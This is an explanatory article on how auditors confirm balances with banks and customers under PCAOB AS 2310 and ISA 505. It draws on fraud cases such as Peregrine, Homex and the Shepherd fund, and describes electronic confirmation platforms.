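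If the auditor cannot get access to one party and writes to another instead, the restriction may cast doubt on the second party's answer, according to the PCAOB. EY's reported reliance on Wirecard's trustee would be an example if EY used the trustee because it could not get access to OCBC. If no suitable party is available, the auditor should use alternative procedures.

These rules apply to what the auditor already knows. Paragraph .10 covers information of which the auditor "is aware" and does not require the auditor to investigate every confirming party. After McKesson & Robbins, the SEC wanted auditors to establish the reliability of unknown agents by independent methods, a stronger demand. An auditor who knew nothing against McKesson's five supposed Canadian suppliers would have had little to consider under paragraph .10 alone.

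The company usually supplies the addresses. The PCAOB requires the auditor to determine that they are correct but does not prescribe how. Some auditors compare some or all of them with the postal addresses or email domains on the confirming parties' websites. ISA 505's guidance calls for testing some or all of the addresses before sending requests, and suggests rechecking the original address before a follow-up. For requests sent through an electronic platform, the platform's own address checks may be enough if the auditor has evaluated them.

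One commenter told the PCAOB that it should not specifically require address checks, because they would not deter people intent on deceiving auditors. The PCAOB answered that a correct address is "critically important" to the effectiveness of confirmation. It kept the requirement but left examples of checks out of the standard, so auditors would not mistake them for the only steps available. It did not respond to the point about deterrence.

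The commenter was partly right. Someone who invents a customer can also build it a website showing the same address as the company's books, so a match doesn't prove that the customer is real. For an unfamiliar customer, the auditor also needs evidence that the business exists and trades.

A real bank's address is much harder to fake, because the auditor can find it without the company's help. If the auditor had called the bank on a telephone number that did not come from Peregrine's papers, the bank would probably have said that the post office box was not its address. That check could have kept the request from reaching Wasendorf even if it did not deter him.

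### Who may send the request

The auditor must send the request directly to the confirming party and arrange for the reply to come directly back to them. In practice, the auditor posts or emails the request without involving the company's staff and gives their own address for the reply.

The company supplies the balances and contact details, and its managers may have to authorise the confirming party to answer. The auditor can collect a signed authorisation and then complete and post the request without giving the letter back to the company.

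Auditors do not always follow this rule. PCAOB inspectors found cases in which company staff had helped to send or receive confirmations. The board has also brought enforcement cases over auditors' loss of control of confirmations, including one in 2011 against Price Waterhouse, Bangalore, which had audited Satyam.

The PCAOB's 2022 proposal caused a dispute over internal auditors, the employees who check a company's operations and controls for its management and directors. An outside auditor may use them as assistants on some tasks, and under the old AS 2310 the duty to keep control of confirmations did not rule this out. The proposal barred them from selecting the items, sending the requests and receiving the replies, because their involvement would create a risk that someone could intercept and alter the requests or replies.

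Many commenters objected, including internal auditors and companies that employ them. They thought the proposal cast doubt on internal auditors' competence, objectivity and independence, and some argued that it contradicted the PCAOB's own standard on using internal auditors' work. Investor groups, audit firms and others supported the restriction. A few commenters said outside auditors did not use internal auditors for these tasks anyway, but one expected current practice to change.

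The PCAOB replied that it had not meant to cast doubt on internal auditors' abilities. It kept the restriction on them but replaced the list of things they may not do with a statement that the outside auditor should select the items to confirm, send the requests and receive the responses. A footnote allows internal auditors to help with other parts of the process.

The restriction makes sense even if every internal auditor is honest and capable. They work for the company under audit, so a senior manager who wanted to stop a letter could put pressure on them, and the outside auditor would have no good way of knowing afterwards. The outside auditor loses little by the restriction, since internal auditors can still do other work, such as gathering the documents that explain a difference.

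### The texts in force in late 2026

The new AS 2310 applies to fiscal years ending on or after June 15, 2025, so 2025 is the first year it covers for a company whose fiscal year is the calendar year.

The ISA 505 in force as of early December 2026 is much older. The IAASB's *External Confirmations* project page dates the standard's approval to September 2008, and the standard applies to periods beginning on or after December 15, 2009.

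Changes to ISA 330 could also affect confirmation, because that standard requires auditors to consider it. On August 5, the IAASB (2026) announced a consultation on revisions to ISA 330 and to its standards on audit evidence and analytical procedures. The IAASB's *Strengthening the Risk-Based Audit Framework* gives December 15, 2026 as the deadline for comments. The board plans to finalize the revisions in the fourth quarter of 2027, one quarter before the new ISA 505. In September, the board discussed the draft of the new ISA 505 and further amendments to ISA 330 that would follow from its work on confirmations and inventory.

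The FRC issued its revised UK standard in October 2023, ahead of the international revision, effective for periods beginning on or after December 15, 2024. The FRC's *ISA (UK) 505* (2025) page lists an updated edition from October 2025. Besides banning negative requests, the 2023 revision counts an auditor's direct access to a third party's records as a form of confirmation, whereas the PCAOB treats it as an alternative to confirmation. Under either rule, such access can replace a letter to the bank. The FRC warns that a software interface may show that an amount is accurate without showing that nothing is missing, so the auditor may need other evidence of completeness. Ireland has made the same main changes, with the same effective date, according to Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Revised ISA (Ireland) 505 External Confirmations*.

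## Judging replies, silence and refusals

Suppose the furniture maker's auditor has sent every request to the right address. The bank confirms the account balance, the hotel disagrees about what it owes, several customers never answer, and the finance director asks the auditor to leave one customer alone. The auditor has to decide how far to trust each answer and what other work to do.

In 2023, the PCAOB reviewed past enforcement cases and noted that the SEC had sometimes accused auditors of designing their confirmation procedures badly, but had more often accused them of misjudging replies or doing too little about missing and doubtful ones. Enforcement cases are not a random sample of audits, and misjudged replies may be overrepresented because they leave a document in the file for investigators to find. Still, the pattern fits what happened at Peregrine in 2011, when the NFA had the bank's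 true figure and then accepted a forged correction.

### Is the reply genuine?

The PCAOB gives three examples of signs that someone may have intercepted or altered a request or reply:

- The reply comes from a different postal or email address from the one on the request.
- The reply has no signature and nothing else that identifies the confirming party.
- The reply includes no copy of the request, no email chain and no other sign that the sender is answering the auditor.

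When a reply comes from a different address than the one the auditor wrote to, the reason is often innocent. Some organisations answer all confirmation requests from one central email account, wherever the request arrived. An auditor might write to a shared mailbox and get an answer from the individual account of the employee who monitors it. In both cases the auditor can check with the organisation that the second address belongs to it, and note the check in the audit file. One commenter told the PCAOB that this paperwork could be onerous when the reason for the difference was obvious, but the board still expects auditors to do it.

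A reply without a copy of the request may also have an innocent explanation, since a bank might answer with its own letter. Another commenter feared that auditors would have to treat every such reply as unreliable. The PCAOB kept it as an example of a warning sign, but said that an auditor who follows up on a warning sign may find that nobody has interfered. A missing signature is harder to follow up if nothing else shows who sent the reply, because the auditor doesn't know whom to ask.

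The simplest way to check an emailed reply is to telephone the confirming party and ask whether it sent the message. The guidance to ISA 505, which Australian auditors have in the AUASB's *Application and Other Explanatory Material*, suggests this as an option. The phone number should not come from the reply or the company's files. PCAOB inspectors have found auditors who did not consider verifying the source of electronic replies.

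The three signs help when someone interferes with a request that the auditor addressed correctly, but they are of little use when the address was wrong from the start, as it was for Peregrine's outside accountant.

A genuine reply can also be unreliable. Suppose the auditor learns, after the hotel has replied, that the hotel's owner is the finance director's brother. The auditor chose the hotel as an independent party and now has reason to doubt its independence. The PCAOB requires auditors to consider such information when they evaluate the reply, along with any disclaimer in it, such as a statement that the sender accepts no responsibility for errors. Under ISA 505's guidance, restrictive wording does not necessarily make a reply unreliable.

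An auditor can set a reply aside without proving it was forged. Under the PCAOB standard, an auditor who cannot determine that a reply is reliable must perform alternative procedures for that item and reconsider the risk of fraud. Under the AUASB text, the auditor first looks for further evidence to resolve the doubt, then reassesses the risks and the rest of the planned work if the reply proves unreliable.

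### Replies sent to the company and spoken replies

A hotel clerk who writes to the furniture maker every week may send the completed form there out of habit, instead of to the auditor. The auditor then has to ask the hotel to send the reply again, directly. If the furniture maker has already handed over the first copy, the auditor should keep it and compare the two, because a difference between them would be far more serious than a clerk's mistake.

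Telephone answers cause more disagreement. One commenter argued to the PCAOB that a video recording of a call with someone at the confirming party should count for as much as a written reply. The board kept its rule that only a written reply counts, but it allowed auditors to consider a recording or an oral answer when deciding how much other testing an item needs. ISA 505's guidance suggests asking the speaker to put the answer in writing and, if nothing arrives, looking for other evidence to support the oral answer.

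A written reply records exactly what the confirming party stated and as of what date, and a later auditor or inspector can read it. A clerk on the telephone may be answering from memory. The commenter still had a point, because a recorded call that the auditor made to a bank's published number might be better evidence than a letter of unknown origin, and the false confirmation at Parmalat was in writing. Telephone calls are better suited to finding out who sent a written reply than to replacing one.

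### When the figures differ

An exception can concern information the auditor didn't ask about. One commenter wanted to limit the term to information the auditor had originally sought to confirm, but the PCAOB refused. Suppose the bank confirms the $2.4 million deposit and mentions that it has also lent the furniture maker $500,000. If the company told the auditor it had no loans, the loan is an exception. The narrower definition would have excluded such differences, even though they can reveal debts the company left out.

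Some exceptions have harmless causes. The hotel says it owed $45,000 on December 31, while the furniture maker's books show $60,000. The hotel may have mailed a $15,000 cheque on December 30 that arrived on January 3. It would then have deducted the payment before the furniture maker received it, and January's bank records should show the deposit. But the furniture maker may instead have billed the hotel for chairs it never delivered, or an employee may have stolen an earlier payment. Either would mean that the books overstate what the hotel owes.

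In a similar example from the PCAOB, an auditor asks a customer to confirm a $20,000 invoice, and the customer replies that only $18,000 is outstanding. The auditor investigates and learns that the customer had overpaid a different invoice and applied the surplus to this one, while the company had applied it differently. The two figures could both be right if, for example, the other invoice was for $10,000, the customer paid $12,000, and the company left the extra $2,000 as a credit on the customer's account.

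| | Customer's records | Company's records |
|---|---|---|
| Balance on the $20,000 invoice | $18,000 | $20,000 |
| Credit not matched to any invoice | None | $2,000 |
| Total the customer owes | $18,000 | $18,000 |

The two sides agree on the total, so the company has not overstated what the customer owes. The company's ledger alone cannot establish this, because someone who had made a mistake or stolen $2,000 could also have written the entry that explains the difference. The PCAOB says the auditor would also examine outside evidence, such as purchase orders and the customer's payments. Here, the purchase order for the second sale should support a price of $10,000, and the payment record should show that $12,000 arrived. If only $10,000 arrived, the explanation is wrong and the auditor still has to account for the $2,000 difference.

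The PCAOB added the requirement for outside evidence in response to commenters who wanted to stop auditors from dismissing differences as "isolated exceptions". Under its note, an auditor "generally" needs external information to decide that an exception is not a misstatement. The word "generally" allows for simple cases, such as when the auditor typed the wrong figure in the request and the customer's answer matches the company's ledger.

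Even a harmless difference may point to a weakness in how the company keeps its books. For example, a company that often credits payments to the wrong invoices might eventually lose track of what its customers owe. One commenter asked the PCAOB to excuse auditors from considering this possibility when a difference came from timing or a clerical error, but the board declined.

If the difference is an error and the auditor tested only a sample, the auditor also has to estimate the error in the untested items. Suppose the sampled invoices total $500,000 out of $5 million in receivables and contain one error of $2,000. Scaling up in proportion gives an estimated error of $20,000. Treating the $2,000 as an isolated error would leave out the estimated $18,000 in the untested items.

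### The Homex audits

Desarrolladora Homex was a homebuilder based in Sinaloa, Mexico, with shares on the New York Stock Exchange, according to the SEC's notice for harmed investors, *In the Matter of Mancera, S.C., et al* (2022). The SEC (2020) described a $3.3 billion accounting fraud in which Homex reported fake sales of more than 100,000 homes between 2010 and 2012. In an earlier court complaint, the SEC (2017) alleged that a second set of books contained manually entered revenue from these sales and matching false entries for costs and inventory.

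Invented sales normally leave customer debts that nobody pays. The SEC alleged that Homex's executives used purported factoring deals to bring in cash and keep those debts from growing abnormally. In factoring, a company sells the debts its customers owe it for cash, usually to a bank. The concealment therefore involved Homex's finances as well as its sales records, which made the banks an important source of evidence.

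Homex's auditor was Mancera, the Mexican member firm of Ernst & Young Global. The SEC found that the partner in charge, Alejandro Valdez Mendoza, and the senior manager, Angel Radames Corral Nieblas, failed to properly evaluate responses to certain bank confirmations. The PCAOB says the requests concerned Homex's cash balances, and it lists the case among several in which properly performed confirmation might have led to the discovery of a fraud.

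Neither regulator's summary describes what the banks wrote. The replies could have shown signs of tampering, reported a different balance or left a question unanswered, and each would have required a different next step from the auditor. The finding shows that replies arrived and that the auditors did not deal with them properly, so the failure came after the requests were sent.

The auditors had other chances to see that something was wrong. During site visits, the audit team found an inconsistency indicating that Homex had counted revenue from homes that were not substantially built. The SEC found that Valdez and Corral had failed to document it, had not properly trained or supervised the staff making the visits, and had not properly tested journal entries at some Homex entities for signs of fraud. A doubtful bank reply is more worrying when the company has also reported an unfinished house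 as sold, but someone on the audit has to consider the two together.

Mancera agreed to pay about $1.6 million, including a $500,000 penalty. The SEC suspended Valdez and Corral from practising before it as accountants. Valdez may apply for reinstatement after five years and Corral after two. All three settled without admitting or denying the findings.

### When nobody answers

Under the PCAOB definition, a nonresponse includes silence, a request returned undelivered, and a letter in which the confirming party declines to answer. These can mean different things. A large retailer's refusal tells the auditor little about the company under audit if the retailer refuses all auditors, but when a letter to a supposedly active customer comes back undelivered, the customer may not exist.

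If a request goes unanswered, the auditor first follows up. The PCAOB had proposed requiring a second request unless the auditor knew that the party was unlikely to answer, but several audit firms called this too prescriptive. The final standard requires a follow-up in every case and leaves the form to the auditor, so an automated reminder is enough. A reminder works if the customer forgot to reply, but it won't help if the original request went to the wrong place.

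The number of replies may also indicate a fraud risk if it is lower or higher than the auditor expected, according to ISA 505's guidance in the AUASB text. A high response rate is easy to overlook as a warning sign because it looks like success. It can be suspicious because some real customers don't reply, having lost the letter or gone on holiday, whereas someone forging replies has a reason to answer every request.

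If the follow-up gets no reply, the auditor performs alternative procedures. The PCAOB gives examples of these procedures for four kinds of item. The last column lists weaknesses the auditor would need to consider.

| Item | Alternative procedures | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | View the account on the bank's secure website | The website is a fake |
| Customer debts | Match later payments to the invoices, or examine shipping documents, purchase orders and contracts | The company forged the documents, or the payments came from someone other than the customer |
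| Terms of a deal | Read the signed contract, compare it with industry norms and talk to others involved, such as banks or lawyers | The parties have a side agreement that nobody mentions |
| Unpaid supplier bills | Examine later payments and suppliers' letters | The company has hidden a bill and has not yet paid it |

These tests usually give weaker evidence than a good confirmation because most of the documents reach the auditor through the company. The PCAOB notes that alternative procedures using outside information are generally better than those that rely only on the company's own records. For example, a carrier's delivery receipt is better evidence than a dispatch note the company wrote.

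Later payments can mislead an auditor, as they did at McKesson & Robbins, where much of the money that seemed to come from customers was the company's own. An auditor therefore has to check who sent the payment as well as how much arrived.

In an ordinary audit, though, a later payment can be better evidence than a signature on a pre-filled request. If the hotel pays the $60,000 in January, and the bank's records show that the money came from the hotel and matched the invoice, the auditor has good evidence that the debt was real. One commenter wanted the PCAOB to make auditors examine payments, shipping documents and other papers whenever a request about a customer's debt went unanswered. The board declined to require any particular test because it could not describe the right procedures for every situation.

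Auditors may sometimes leave a nonresponse unresolved. In the PCAOB's example, an auditor selects 50 invoices, receives satisfactory replies for 45, and clears two more through alternative procedures. The auditor does nothing further about the remaining three, having worked out that the conclusion would be the same even if all three were completely false.

Suppose each of the 50 invoices is for $10,000, and the company's receivables total $2 million. The three unanswered invoices make up $30,000 of the $500,000 sample, or 6 percent. If the auditor treats them as entirely false and applies the same percentage to all receivables, the estimated error is $120,000. The auditor may stop only if that figure, added to the other uncorrected errors in receivables, would not change the conclusion about the accounts.

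The calculation gives a conservative amount, since most unanswered invoices are probably genuine, but it does not show why the three customers did not reply. If all three were new, large and introduced by the same sales manager, the auditor would have a reason to investigate regardless of the total. The PCAOB requires the auditor to consider what a failed confirmation implies for the risk of fraud, even when the sum is small. The AUASB text, following ISA 505, is stricter and calls for alternative procedures for each nonresponse.

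ISA 505's guidance, as the AUASB gives it, describes two situations in which no other evidence can replace a reply. In the first, the information that would support the managers' claim exists only outside the company. In the second, the risk of collusion, or of managers overriding the company's controls, is so high that the auditor cannot rely on the company's evidence. Cash that a trustee supposedly holds at a foreign bank could easily fit both descriptions. If the auditor has decided that only a reply would be sufficient and none arrives, the auditor then considers what this means for the audit opinion.

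### When managers refuse permission

Managers may also try to stop the auditor from asking, for example by forbidding a letter to a particular customer or withholding the authorisation a bank needs before it will answer. Paragraphs 8 and 9 of ISA 505 deal with a refusal to let the auditor send a request, and the AUASB reproduces them in its own standard.

1. The auditor asks for the reason and looks for evidence that it is true and reasonable.
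2. The auditor considers what the refusal implies about the risk of error or fraud, and about the rest of the audit.
3. The auditor performs alternative procedures.
4. If the refusal is unreasonable, or the alternative procedures do not produce reliable evidence, the auditor informs those who oversee the company's management, usually the directors, and considers the effect on the audit opinion.

According to the AUASB, a common reason for managers to refuse to let the auditor send a confirmation request is a legal dispute or negotiation with the other party, which a badly timed letter might affect. Suppose the furniture maker's finance director says the company is suing a customer over an unpaid bill. The auditor could check this by reading the court papers or asking the company's lawyers. If the dispute is real, the refusal may be reasonable, but the auditor still needs evidence about the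 debt, and the dispute may mean the customer will not pay.

The fourth step applies to an unreasonable refusal even if the alternative procedures go well. This makes sense because the managers who blocked the letter may also control the documents the auditor has to use instead, as the president of McKesson & Robbins and his brothers did.

The PCAOB did not put these steps into its new confirmation standard. One commenter suggested requiring auditors to ask managers for their reasons and consider whether the request pointed to a risk of misstatement. The board answered that its other standards already covered such requests, since they require auditors to report unreasonable restrictions to the audit committee and to consider fraud risks, which may include managers withholding evidence. Another commenter said it had rarely seen such requests outside financial services. The international text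 is more useful to an auditor facing a refusal, because it sets out in one place what to do and requires evidence for the managers' explanation.

A refusal need not affect the audit opinion if the auditor can get enough evidence in another way. The PCAOB gives the example of an auditor who can neither confirm receivables nor test them by other procedures, which it treats as a limitation on the scope of the audit.

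Under ISA 705, the international standard on modified opinions, if the possible errors are material but not pervasive, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, stating that the accounts are fair except for the possible effects of what the auditor could not check. If the errors could undermine the accounts as a whole and the managers imposed the restriction, the auditor must resign if that is practicable and legal. Otherwise the auditor disclaims an opinion, telling readers that there was not enough evidence to form one.

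## How electronic confirmation platforms work and how they spread

A manager who controls the address on a bank confirmation has no reason to refuse the auditor permission to send it. At Peregrine, the NFA and the outside accountant were free to send confirmation requests because the letters went to Wasendorf's post office box instead of the bank. Electronic confirmation platforms gave auditors a way to reach the bank without relying on an address from the client.

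A platform is an intermediary, usually a website on which auditors and confirming parties both have accounts. The best known is Confirmation.com, now Confirmation, which Brian Fox founded in 2000. In his 2012 presentation on Peregrine, Fox gave three questions for judging an electronic confirmation:

1. Is the confirmation service secure?
2. Are the audit firm and the responding organisation legitimate?
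3. Are the individual auditor and the clerk who answers authorised?

A posted letter gives the auditor little help with the last two.

### One request through a platform

An international patent application, *Systems, Methods and Computer Readable Medium Providing Automated Third-Party Confirmations* (2005), describes one design in detail. Suppose the furniture maker's auditor wants to confirm the $2.4 million through a platform that uses this design.

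The auditor first enrols with a name, firm, address and phone number, and receives a login. This step mainly protects the bank and its customers, because anyone can print an audit firm's letterhead, and a bank that answers a false request by post may give a stranger its customer's balance. A login prevents this only if the operator checks that the firm is real before issuing one. *Confirmation, part of Thomson Reuters*, a page carrying the vendor's wording on the website of UK Finance, the British banking trade body, says that requests come from validated audit firms and always include the client's authority.

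The furniture maker then has to authorise the bank to answer. In the 2005 design, the platform emails the company an authorisation number, the company passes it to the auditor, and the auditor enters it with the request. The number stops working after a set limit, such as 30 days or three uses, or when the company cancels it. The accounting firm BNN describes a simpler version in *The Benefits of Utilizing Electronic Confirmations for Clients and Auditors*. The company authorises each of its banks on the website, and the auditor then requests the account balances.

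With paper confirmations, according to the patent application, most auditors had the client fill in the form or supply the bank's address, which gave the client a chance to misdirect the request. On the platform, the furniture maker can give or withhold permission but does not need to handle the request. However, the 2005 design also lets the client submit a request itself, and under the PCAOB's current standard, an auditor should not rely on such a request.

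Next, the auditor picks the bank from a list. A large bank may have several entries. Bank of America's *CPA Contact Lists* give "Bank of America - Australia" as the entry to select for certain Australian accounts. Because the auditor selects an entry instead of copying an address from the client's files, the client cannot send the request to an accomplice. The patent application says that a client could direct a paper request to its own house, or to a friend or relative. It also says that auditors were usually not allowed to write to a post office box, though the NFA and Peregrine's accountant both wrote to one.

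Moving the request online would stop this attack only if the platform's operator had checked for itself that each entry in its list of banks really belonged to the bank. In the 2005 design, the client registers its bank's name, address, phone number and email. If the operator sent requests to that email address without checking it, Wasendorf could have entered one of his own.

A bank employee then logs in, looks up the account in the bank's records and enters the balance for the date the auditor chose. If the account number or date is wrong, the employee rejects the request and gives a reason. According to a review in CPA Practice Advisor (2010), only registered users of Confirmation.com can sign off a reply. To fake a reply, a forger would need a bank employee's login, whereas the forger at Parmalat needed only the bank's stationery and a signature.

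Finally, the platform stores the reply and the auditor logs in to read it. With paper, according to the patent application, an auditor working away from the office sometimes had to wait beside a fax machine for the bank's reply. Thomson Reuters, which owns Confirmation, tells banks that the service keeps a traceable record of each person's activity. Such a record would have been useful at Peregrine in May 2011, when the NFA let a forged "correction" replace the bank's true reply. A genuine correction should come from the bank's own account on the platform, and the log should show who entered it. A forged fax could still reach the auditor outside the platform, so the auditor has to check any correction that arrives that way.

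These steps deal with Fox's second and third questions. The first question is harder to answer, because a break-in at the platform could affect replies from many banks at once. The auditor needs separate evidence about the platform's own controls.

### The Shepherd fund

An auditor can learn something from the authorisation step before the bank answers. James A. Shepherd ran the Shepherd Major Play Option Fund, a North Carolina investment fund that told investors it would trade options on commodity futures. Starting in 2006, he took investors' money for personal spending, trading in his own accounts and paying investors in another of his funds. According to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of North Carolina's *Final Judgment and Consent Order of Permanent Injunction* (2016), he misappropriated or mixed with other money at least $4.45 million. Shepherd admitted all the findings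 in the order.

Every year the fund's auditor asked the bank to confirm the balance and mailed the request to P.O. Box 597 in Southern Pines, an address supplied by Shepherd, who owned the box. He returned false confirmations for the seven annual audits from 2006 to 2012. When the NFA wrote to the same box during its 2009 examination, Shepherd forged a reply that gave the balance as $3,941,516, when the account held about $641,516.

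The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Western District of North Carolina described how Shepherd deceived the auditor in *Investment Fund Owner And Operator Agrees To Plead Guilty To Defrauding Investors*. The auditor addressed the confirmation letters to "Charles Fisher", a bank employee whom Shepherd had invented. Shepherd also controlled Fisher's supposed fax number, so the auditor could not have verified a reply by faxing Fisher. Shepherd made the bank statements by typing false numbers over real ones in Adobe Acrobat. According to the court order, the account held about $59,876 at the end of 2010, but his version showed $4,559,876, which is the real balance with two digits added in front.

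In February 2013 Shepherd filed accounts showing $6,041,085 at the bank at the end of 2012, when the real balance was about $81,584. The next month, prosecutors said, the accountant insisted on verifying the balance through Confirmation.com. Shepherd delayed and then refused to authorise it. On March 26 the accountant told the NFA that nobody could still rely on the audit opinion.

Shepherd agreed to plead guilty to securities fraud that June. Prosecutors said he had defrauded more than 100 investors of about $6 million. The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and for Civil Monetary Penalties* (2013) alleged that he had solicited about $10 million from some 176 people, which is the amount they put in rather than the amount they lost. In 2016 the court ordered him and his company to pay a $7 million penalty and about $8.06 million in restitution (CFTC, 2016).

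In its press release, *Confirmation.com Uncovers Another Multi-Million Dollar Financial Fraud* (2013), the vendor said that an auditor for the NFA had insisted on the electronic check. Prosecutors said that the accountant who provided the fund's audit reports had insisted on it. Their version, which the release also quotes, is probably right. The release also overstates what the platform did. Shepherd never authorised a request, so the bank had nothing to answer. The accountant withdrew the opinion after a refusal, without seeing the true balance.

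Shepherd could agree to a paper confirmation every year because he would answer it himself. Once the accountant insisted on the platform, Shepherd could either authorise the bank to report $81,584 or refuse and look suspicious. An honest manager with $6 million in the bank would have much less reason to refuse.

How strongly a refusal suggests fraud depends on how often honest clients also refuse. Suppose auditors ask 10,000 clients to authorise electronic confirmation, and 10 of those clients have reported cash that doesn't exist. Nine of the 10 refuse, as do 2 percent of the honest clients, perhaps because they worry about privacy or never get round to it. Of the roughly 209 refusals, 9 come from fraudsters, so a refusal raises the chance of fraud from 0.1 percent to about 4 percent. The auditor should investigate, but most of the clients who refused are honest.

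Fox was less cautious, saying in the press release that by refusing, Shepherd was "essentially admitting guilt". Shepherd had already agreed to plead guilty, which made that conclusion easier to draw. In both the Peregrine and Shepherd cases, the manager who refused turned out to be a fraudster, but these cases don't show how many honest managers refuse. A refusal should weigh more if the client has no good explanation or has willingly authorised paper letters for years.

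### How banks made the platform hard to avoid

An auditor can offer a client this choice only if the client's bank uses the platform. Fox started the company while at Vanderbilt University's business school, according to the company's press release *Cloud-Based Audit Security Service Confirmation.com Sees Rapid Bank Adoption in 2014* (2014). Large audit firms were slow to adopt the platform. *Better Evidence Gathering* (Journal of Accountancy, April 2008) reported that one of the Big Four, the four largest international accounting networks, was running a limited pilot in the southeastern United States.

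Banks then sped up adoption by requiring electronic requests. On October 1, 2008, Bank of America stopped answering paper requests and began accepting only electronic ones sent through a designated provider, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Guidance for Dealing With Electronic Confirmations* (2008). The company says that four of the ten largest banks required its service starting in 2008, and that it expanded rapidly as a result. Fox told Eleanor Bloxham, a corporate governance adviser, that 25 banks required it by August 2012 (*Preventing a Peregrine repeat for less than a dollar a day*, 2012).

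Banks had practical reasons to prefer the platform. The patent application describes them paying overtime and hiring temporary staff to answer paper forms at busy times of the year. CPA Academy's *To Confirm or Not to Confirm* says many had already centralised their replies, which would have made it easier to move the work to one website. The platform also charged auditors, not banks, so a bank could require the service without paying for it. Fox gave Bloxham a price of $23 to $115 for confirming all of a client's accounts at one bank as of one date. The auditor could not go to another bank instead, because only the bank that held the account could confirm it.

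Some accounts of electronic confirmation start with Parmalat instead. Malloy, for example, opens an article about Confirmation.com with the forged Bank of America letter and then presents the service as a way to prevent such frauds. But the company was already three years old when Parmalat collapsed in December 2003, and although Bank of America was early to stop accepting paper requests, it kept answering them for nearly five years after the collapse.

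There is also little sign that use of the platform rose sharply after the Parmalat scandal. In August 2014 the company said it had handled more confirmations in the previous twelve months than in its first eight years, which would include all the time between the scandal and the first bank requirements. The background section of the 2005 patent application lists delay, cost and the opportunity for fraud as reasons for the invention, but does not mention Parmalat. The scandal gave the company a good example to show customers, and it may have influenced some banks. The evidence that bank requirements were the main cause of the platform's spread is much stronger, though much of it comes from the company itself.

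Regulators did not lead the change either. The PCAOB asked for views on revising its confirmation standard in 2009 and proposed a new one in 2010, but did not adopt it. It returned to the subject in 2022, partly because auditors were using intermediaries more. In 2012 a PCAOB spokesperson told Bloxham that the board had no jurisdiction over firms that provide electronic confirmation. Bloxham was uneasy that banks were making auditors use a service that no regulator formally oversaw. She also thought competitors might struggle to catch up, and suggested that regulators certify providers.

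### Present reach

The best independent evidence on the platform's growth is *An Exploration of Bank Confirmation Process Automation* (Caster, Elder and Janvrin, 2021), which used data from the largest US provider and found a significant increase in electronic confirmation in the United States and abroad. An earlier version, *Automating the Bank Confirmation Process*, covers 2006 to 2015 and reports growth among audit firms of all sizes. The data therefore start too late to show what happened just after the Parmalat scandal.

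Fewer than 2 percent of electronic confirmations in the study had an error that required the auditor to confirm again. Errors by auditors were almost five times as likely as errors by bank employees, and most involved an invalid account number. Auditors at the Big Four made significantly more errors than auditors at other national firms. A list of validated banks does not stop an auditor from typing the wrong account number, although the bank can reject the request.

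In Banking Exchange's *Confirmations confirmed*, the company's chief executive said that the error rate for paper could be more than 40 percent. That figure can't be compared with the 2 percent to work out how many errors the platform removed. The patent application gives a lower figure for paper, with complications in 20 to 40 percent of cases, and includes requests that nobody answered, whereas Caster and colleagues counted only errors that required another confirmation.

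Thomson Reuters agreed in June 2019 to buy the company for an undisclosed price (Thomson Reuters, 2019) and completed the purchase on July 22. At that point the service had more than 16,000 audit firms and 4,000 "banks and departments" in 170 countries, by the companies' count. In 2014 it had 12,000 accounting firms and more than 700 banks, so the number of firms grew by about a third. The growth in banks is harder to judge, because the 2019 figure includes departments and one large bank may have many. Thomson Reuters' *Streamline your audit confirmation responses*, a 2026 page, still gives the number as more than 4,000 and says that the world's biggest financial institutions answer only through the platform.

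Nearly all large audit firms use electronic confirmation, but 60 to 70 percent of small ones do not yet use a platform, according to Thomson Reuters' *The state of bank confirmations in 2026*. Thomson Reuters sells to both groups and does not explain how it arrived at those figures. The same article calls platforms "practically essential" for complying with the PCAOB's new standard, but the PCAOB describes the standard as applying to all methods of confirmation, including paper.

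The bank's policy often matters more to an auditor than the standard. Eastern Bank's *Online Confirmation Requests* tells auditors to use Confirmation for all future requests they would otherwise mail, fax or email. According to its contact lists, Bank of America accepts requests for many accounts only through the platform but still provides for paper letters to Beijing. An auditor of an international company may therefore need both methods for accounts at the same bank.

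### Japan's shared centre and a European rival

Japan's largest audit firms built their own platform. Koyano CPA (2024), a Japanese accounting firm, describes the earlier paper procedure. The client prepares the letters, has the auditor check them, stamps them with its seal and gives the originals to the auditor, who posts them and collects the replies.

The newer system, Balance Gateway, divides the work in a similar way. According to Deloitte's brochure *Balance Gateway*, the client fills in an online form, the auditor approves it, the confirming party enters an answer and the auditor reviews the answer. A service centre helps with the paperwork. The brochure says the system draws on the expertise of four audit firms.

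Balance Gateway is for a company's customers and other trading partners, whose addresses are harder to check than those of banks. An operator can validate a few thousand banks and reuse the results for every audit. This is harder for a customer like the furniture maker's hotel, which may never have received a confirmation request from anyone else. If the client enters the hotel's contact details, those details still need the same independent check as the address on a posted request.

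Ownership by audit firms also has a drawback. Bloxham thought it an advantage that none of the Big Four ran Confirmation.com, because this let the service provide an independent check. But audit firms have a strong interest in a reliable system, since they may have to answer for an audit that relied on a false reply.

In Europe, Confirmation competes with Circit, a private company based in Dublin. Circit's *The Confirmation Blind Spot* argues that most banks have only moved the old manual process onto a screen. This is a sales pitch, but it fits the 2005 design, in which a bank clerk could look up the balance by hand and type it in. According to the UK Finance page, Confirmation also offers automated replies. If a bank's software copies the balance directly from its ledger, no clerk can mistype or deliberately change it, but any mistake in the ledger still reaches the auditor.

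| Platform | Owner | Main confirming parties | Is use compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Thomson Reuters | Banks | Not under PCAOB rules, but some banks accept no other method |
| Balance Gateway | Japan's large audit firms, through a shared centre | Customers and other trading partners | Not by law; its brochure calls it a "de facto standard" |
| Circit | Private company | Banks | Not by law; it depends on which platform the bank has joined |

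## Checking a platform before use, or reading the bank's records directly

The furniture maker's auditor may not be able to choose how a confirmation request reaches the bank. Many banks answer only through a platform, so the auditor has to rely on the company that runs it.

The auditor is responsible for keeping control of the confirmation even if the bank chose the platform, so the auditor has to check the platform before relying on it. For some accounts, the auditor can instead read the bank's records on the bank's own website, but then has to be sure the website is real.

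### Three checks on a platform

AS 2310 allows either the auditor or the confirming party to engage an intermediary. It makes no provision for one hired by the audited company. In Appendix B of the standard, the PCAOB requires an auditor who uses an intermediary to do three things:

1. Understand the controls that protect requests and replies from interception and alteration.
2. Determine whether those controls are well designed and work in practice.
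3. Assess whether the audited company could override them, for example through ownership, a business relationship or rights in a contract.

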